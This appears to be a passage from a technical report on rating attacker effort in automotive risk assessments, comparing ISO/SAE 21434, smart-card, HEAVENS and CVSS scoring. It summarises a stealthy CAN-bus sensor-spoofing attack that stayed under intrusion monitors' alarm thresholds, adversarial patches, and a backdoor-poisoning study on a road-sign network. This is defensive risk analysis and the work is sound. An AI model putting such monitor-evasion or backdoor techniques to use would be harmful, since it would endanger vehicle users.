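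Price doesn't determine a piece of equipment's class. Breier and Hou treat voltage glitchers, which disturb a chip's power supply so that it skips a step, as specialised equipment, although some cost only tens of dollars. They follow ISO/IEC 18045, whose examples of specialised equipment include power analysis tools and the use of hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. A data-centre processor that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs a second does the work of 250 of the eight-core computers assumed earlier, so by that comparison it is specialised too. But renting one processor for an afternoon takes far less effort than assembling hundreds of PCs.

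It seems reasonable to give a consumer card 0 points, because many households have one. A rented processor could get 0 or 4 points. An analyst who isn't sure can score the path both ways and see whether the rating changes.

Equipment and elapsed time also have to be scored together. By the earlier estimates, preparing one patch against OpenVLA takes about 15 hours on an H100, or between two weeks and five months on eight fast processor cores. Counting only the computation, the H100 route scores 0 for time and at most 4 for equipment. The processor route scores 0 for equipment, and for time it scores 4 at the low estimate or 17 at the high one. Since the standard suggests using the most feasible path, the need for computing power adds at most 4 points, however long the attack would take without an H100. An analyst shouldn't add the 17 points for months on the processor cores to the 4 for the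 H100.

In practice, analysts may not consider the attacker's computer at all. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out a TARA of the networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars. They rated the feasibility of placing a crafted object in the scene, or using a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road, as Medium because the attacker needs physical access or has to get close to the vehicle. They rated the feasibility of slipping manipulated images into the training data, which they considered easy, as High. They don't list points for the five factors, so it isn't clear whether they judged the equipment to be standard or left it out.

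### A lane-keeping attack scored twice

A worked rating shows the effect of one changed assumption most clearly. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attackers in a simulated lane-keeping system, one who has the manufacturer's design data and one who has only traffic recorded from the vehicle's internal network. The controller is a conventional linear quadratic regulator, like the battery controller described earlier, not a neural network. A Kalman filter estimates the vehicle's position for the controller by combining a model of the vehicle with noisy sensor readings.

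The attacker in both cases sits between the sensor that measures the vehicle's position in the lane and the controller. The network, called a CAN bus, doesn't authenticate messages, so the attacker can replace the position reading and leave everything else alone. The attacker without design data first records normal driving and fits a linear formula that predicts the next position from the previous 40 positions, steering commands and yaw rates (how fast the vehicle is turning). During the attack, the controller receives:

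reported position = predicted position ± β · τ · r

Here τ is the prediction error that only 1% of normal readings exceed, β is a multiplier the attacker chooses, and r rises gradually from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.139 and β = 8, the false offset grows to about 1.1 metres. Because it grows slowly, the Kalman filter treats it as a real change in position, and the regulator steers the vehicle to correct an error that doesn't exist. The gradual offset to the drone's height reading, described in the previous section, works the same way.

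The vehicle ended up 1.25 metres from its intended path, past the 0.9-metre limit for staying in its lane, and was outside the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. (The results table gives 1.27 metres and 9.22 seconds.) Seven monitors checked the traffic, including five neural networks trained to detect intrusions. Each was set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal readings, and none flagged more than 2.4% of the readings during the attack.

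Cruder attacks moved the vehicle much further. Freezing the position reading sent it 64 metres off course, but the best monitor flagged 66% of the readings. Random values moved it 25 metres, and several monitors flagged more than 99% of them.

An attacker with the vehicle's equations, the filter's settings and the noise statistics did no better than the one with recordings. The vehicle again moved 1.25 metres off its path, and the highest alarm rate was 2.2%. The two attackers still get very different scores. In the last two rows of the table, both attackers need specialised equipment, such as a rented graphics processor.

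| Factor | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 21, Low | 8, High |
| Sum with specialised equipment | 25 | 12 |
| Feasibility with specialised equipment | Very low | High |

ud din and Ahmed rate the impact as Severe, so the risk value is 3 for the attacker with design data and 5 for the one without. Adding specialised equipment lowers the 3 to 2 and leaves the 5 unchanged. The Severe rating is for leaving the lane "at road speed", but the simulated vehicle weighs 380 kilograms and travels at 20 kilometres an hour.

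The equipment scores of 0 are for a laptop and a device that connects it to the vehicle's network. An operation count supports these scores. Fitting the formula's 121 coefficients to ten minutes of recordings, with one reading every millisecond, takes about 18 billion FLOPs, or less than a second on the modest laptop core assumed earlier. Each prediction during the attack takes about 240 FLOPs.

ud din and Ahmed attribute the whole difference of 13 points to the design data that their attacker doesn't need. Only 7 of those points come from the knowledge factor, though. If that were the only change, the sum would be 14 and the feasibility Medium. The other 6 points come from their judgement that the attack without design data also takes less time and skill, which is plausible but not something the simulation could measure.

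The four extra points change the rating only when a sum is within four points of the next band. They leave the rating unchanged for sums from 0 to 9, but change it for every sum from 10 to 13, for four of the six sums in the Medium band and for four of the five in the Low band. The assumption about hardware therefore matters least for attacks that are already easy, which are usually the ones a manufacturer has to deal with first.

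The attacker's hardware can still change the rating under other scoring schemes. With the finer bands of ISO/IEC 18045, moving from 8 points to 12 raises the required attack potential from basic to enhanced-basic. According to Röttgermann and colleagues, many organisations use a scheme called HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time and gives each of the other four factors between 0 and 3 points. On that scale, the attack from recorded traffic scores 3, which Röttgermann and colleagues would translate as High feasibility. Specialised equipment raises the score to 4, which is Medium. It also raises the score of the attack with design data from 6 to 7, which lowers its feasibility from Medium to Low.

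HEAVENS does not rate elapsed time, so to compare it with the attack-potential method, Röttgermann and colleagues estimate that factor as half the sum of the other four. The two methods then give the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations. But the estimate assumes that attacks that need better equipment also take longer. The opposite is true for computing power, because a faster processor shortens an attack computed in advance.

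None of these schemes considers whether anyone would notice the attack. ud din and Ahmed propose adding this to one of the standard's example formulas:

risk = 1 + I · F · E

I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and E is the fraction of altered readings that the best monitor fails to flag. With this correction, the risk score is still 4.91 for the stealthy attack from recorded traffic, but it falls from 5 to 2.35 for freezing the reading and to 1.01 for random values. The correction probably lowers the score for the frozen reading too little. A monitor that flags two-thirds of several thousand readings would reveal the attack almost at once, so the chance of escaping notice is far smaller than one-third. Detection also reduces the harm only if the vehicle or its driver can respond in time.

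### Discovering an attack and repeating it

An attacker who computes a universal perturbation can reuse it, and others can copy it without computing anything. ISO/SAE 21434 gives an attack a single score, so an analyst has to choose whether to rate the effort of the person who computes the perturbation or of someone who copies it.

Evaluators of smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, rate the effort of identifying an attack separately from the effort of exploiting it. Identification covers finding an attack and showing that it works, and exploitation covers repeating it on another card once the method is known. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) requires this distinction partly because someone may publish a script that carries out the attack. Evaluators then add the two ratings, because a complete attack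 includes both phases.

The smart-card method is based on the general methodology of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes that the general methodology combines the two phases. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the smart-card version as part of the EU's certification scheme. Its *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) applies the same two-phase sum to other secure hardware.

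In a worked example, Thiebeauld (2015) rates an attack that extracts an encryption key by statistical analysis of a chip's measurable emissions.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, which is in the "moderate" band of 25 to 30 that GlobalPlatform quotes for smart cards. These points and bands differ from the automotive ones. Equipment counts in both phases because anyone who repeats the attack has to measure another chip.

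A perturbation computed in advance is different, because only the person who computes it needs the processor. Suppose someone prepares a printed patch against a robot model whose weights are public. An illustrative rating with the automotive points might look like this:

| Factor | Person who computes the patch | Person who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 0 |
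| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 18, Medium | 4, High |

Counting the graphics processor as standard equipment would lower the first sum to 14, which is still Medium. Publishing the pattern changes the rating far more than reclassifying the processor. Sharing a surrogate model has a similar effect, because anyone with a copy can skip the queries and training that produced it. An attacker who computes a new change for every reading gains less from earlier work, because each repetition needs the weights or a surrogate, and a processor fast enough to meet the deadline.

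Breier and Hou find a similar drop for attacks on vehicle hardware. In one example, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check that a control unit makes before it starts or updates its software. With unlimited access to the unit, the first attacker scores 27, or Very low feasibility, mainly because finding the right position and timing takes months. A later attacker who has the published procedure scores 11, or High, even though both need specialised equipment.

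They recommend rating the follower unless evidence shows that an attacker has to repeat the preparatory work on every unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves time for a method to spread. They also recommend rating the window of opportunity as unlimited when every unit contains the same secret, because an attacker can buy a spare part and study it. A controller's weights are usually the same in every unit too.

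Rating only the follower, who copies a known attack, can overstate the risk if nobody has found the attack yet. A software update that changes the network may also make an old perturbation useless, so attackers have to find a new one. Recording separate scores for finding the attack and copying it would let an analyst change the rating when someone publishes a perturbation, without repeating the whole assessment. Adding the scores together, as smart-card evaluators do, would hide how little effort copying takes.

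### Measuring the effort instead of scoring it

Points from a table depend on expert judgement. Schröder and Breier tried to measure the attacker's effort instead. Their framework records the minimum hardware and the time an attack takes, and it counts the steps to get the required knowledge, reach the goal and target particular labels.

The case study was a poisoning attack on a network that recognises German road signs, so it doesn't measure the computation needed to alter one input. The attack tampered with half the training images to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes), using 9% of an eight-core desktop processor and 8,138 megabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 3060 Ti.

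The hardware figures describe what the program used, which isn't necessarily the minimum. The network's 1.4 million or so weights take up less than 6 megabytes, but the memory use is almost exactly the card's full 8 gigabytes. Schröder and Breier built the network with Keras, which usually runs on TensorFlow, and TensorFlow reserves nearly all of a card's memory by default. By the rules given earlier, one training pass over the 133,000 images they report takes about ten minutes on the modest laptop core and half a minute on eight fast cores. Their clean-label attack needs further computation to optimise the poisoned images, but the figures don't show that the attacker needed a graphics processor.

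The damage score of 4.62 also doesn't fit its description. Schröder and Breier describe it as the sum of four performance measures, each subtracted from 1, so it shouldn't exceed 4. The values they report add up to 3.89.

They report steps, time, hardware and damage as four separate results. They didn't combine the effort measurements into one number because they found no common unit for seconds, megabytes, percentages and steps, and had no measurements of other attacks to compare with.

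Attack potential avoids this problem by setting in advance how equipment and time compare. In ISO/SAE 21434, specialised equipment adds 4 points, as much as extending an attack from a day to a month. No experiment establishes that the two deter attackers equally, but for computing power the comparison can be checked roughly. A processor that does a month's work in a day is about 30 times as fast, and an H100 is, by the lower estimate, 25 times as fast as eight fast cores. The 4 points are therefore not absurd for a graphics processor, but the agreement is a coincidence, and the score ignores how easily an attacker can rent one.

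If an analyst records that an attack takes 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 20 gigabytes of memory, someone else can work out how long it would take on newer hardware. They couldn't do that from an equipment score of 4.

### What CVSS counts as complexity

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has separate entries for how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether it depends on a user's action. Three more entries cover the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

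Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, scored eleven kinds of attack on machine learning devices built around microcontrollers. They gave adversarial examples 4.2, or medium severity. Their entries were physical access, high complexity, no privileges, no user interaction and a high impact on integrity alone. For an attack with one high impact that stays within the affected component, the CVSS 3.1 formula reduces to:

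score = 3.595 + 8.22 · V · C · P · U, rounded up to one decimal place

V is 0.20 for physical access, 0.55 for local access, 0.62 for an adjacent network and 0.85 for any network. C is 0.44 for high complexity and 0.77 for low. P and U are both 0.85 when the attacker needs no privileges and no help from a user. For adversarial examples, the total is 3.595 + 0.523 = 4.118, which rounds up to 4.2 and matches the survey's score.

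The other combinations show how much the complexity entry matters:

| Access | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Local | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Adjacent network | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Network | 5.9 | 7.5 |

With physical access, lowering the attack complexity from high to low adds only 0.4 to the score. Allowing the attack over a network adds 1.7, even if the complexity stays high. The formula multiplies the two factors, so complexity matters more when access is easier. Over a network, low complexity raises the score to 7.5, which is high severity.

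All but one of the survey's other scores also follow from its entries. The exception is man-in-the-middle attacks, which the survey rates 7.5 (high severity), although the listed entries produce 6.8 (medium).

Huckelberry and colleagues rate the complexity as high because adversarial examples are hard to carry out in the physical world, where designs, distances, angles, backgrounds and sensors vary. They don't attribute the rating to a shortage of computing power. An analyst who chose high complexity because the attack needs a graphics processor would be using the entry to record a different difficulty.

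The CVSS 3.1 specification could be read as counting computing power toward attack complexity, because it mentions measurable effort in preparing an attack, which could include a long computation. But it defines complexity through conditions beyond the attacker's control, such as the need to gather information about a particular target or to get between two communicating systems. Computing power is not usually such a condition, since an attacker can rent a processor or wait a week.

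CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, is clearer. It limits complexity to the work of getting around built-in security mechanisms and excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. A separate entry covers conditions in the target system that the attack depends on. Neither entry includes the attacker's computation. If overcoming a controller's defence required a more demanding search, an analyst might rate complexity as high because of the defence, but not because of the search time.

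Printed patterns also fit none of the four CVSS entries well. Physical access in CVSS means touching or manipulating the vulnerable component, but someone who puts a patch on a wall may never touch the robot, and the attack doesn't use a network. Huckelberry and colleagues' choice of physical access is still reasonable for someone who tampers with the link between a sensor and a microcontroller.

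The classification matters a lot in a TARA that uses the CVSS method, which bases feasibility only on the product 8.22 · V · C · P · U. ISO/SAE 21434 rates anything up to 1.05 as Very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that an attack with physical access can't score more than 0.91, so it is always rated Very low, whatever hardware the attacker needs.

### Other standards, catalogues and laws

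IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, describes attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation. Security level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources, level 3 against those with sophisticated means and moderate resources, and level 4 against those with extended resources. Guidance in part 3-3 counts high-performance computing and large numbers of computers as extended resources. It doesn't specify how many operations separate the levels, and an attacker with a single rented processor could plausibly fall under level 2 or level 3.

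MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, treats computing power as something an attacker acquires. Its techniques for preparing an attack include obtaining infrastructure, such as cloud services with graphics processors. The catalogue describes attackers' actions but doesn't score their difficulty. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't score attackers' resources either.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its two requirements as a certified system for managing cybersecurity across the manufacturer's organisation and approval of each vehicle type. Manufacturers must assess the risks, and Annex 5 lists threats to consider. According to Breier and Hou, these include the extraction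 of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development and manipulation of electronic hardware. The regulation doesn't specify how much computing power an attacker has.

In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from two EU bodies, Dede, Hamon and colleagues acknowledged that attacks on AI in self-driving cars are complex, but argued that the consequences are serious enough for manufacturers to build defences anyway. They also suggested that manufacturers could use compliance with Regulation 155 to help secure their supply chains.

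The EU AI Act doesn't specify what hardware to assume an attacker has either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses and names adversarial examples among the threats. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the developer must decide what kind of attacker to expect. Pavlitska and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of a high-risk application, but the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws.

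The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. That threshold measures the developer's computation, so a manufacturer assessing a controller still has to choose and justify its own assumption about how much computation an attacker can do.
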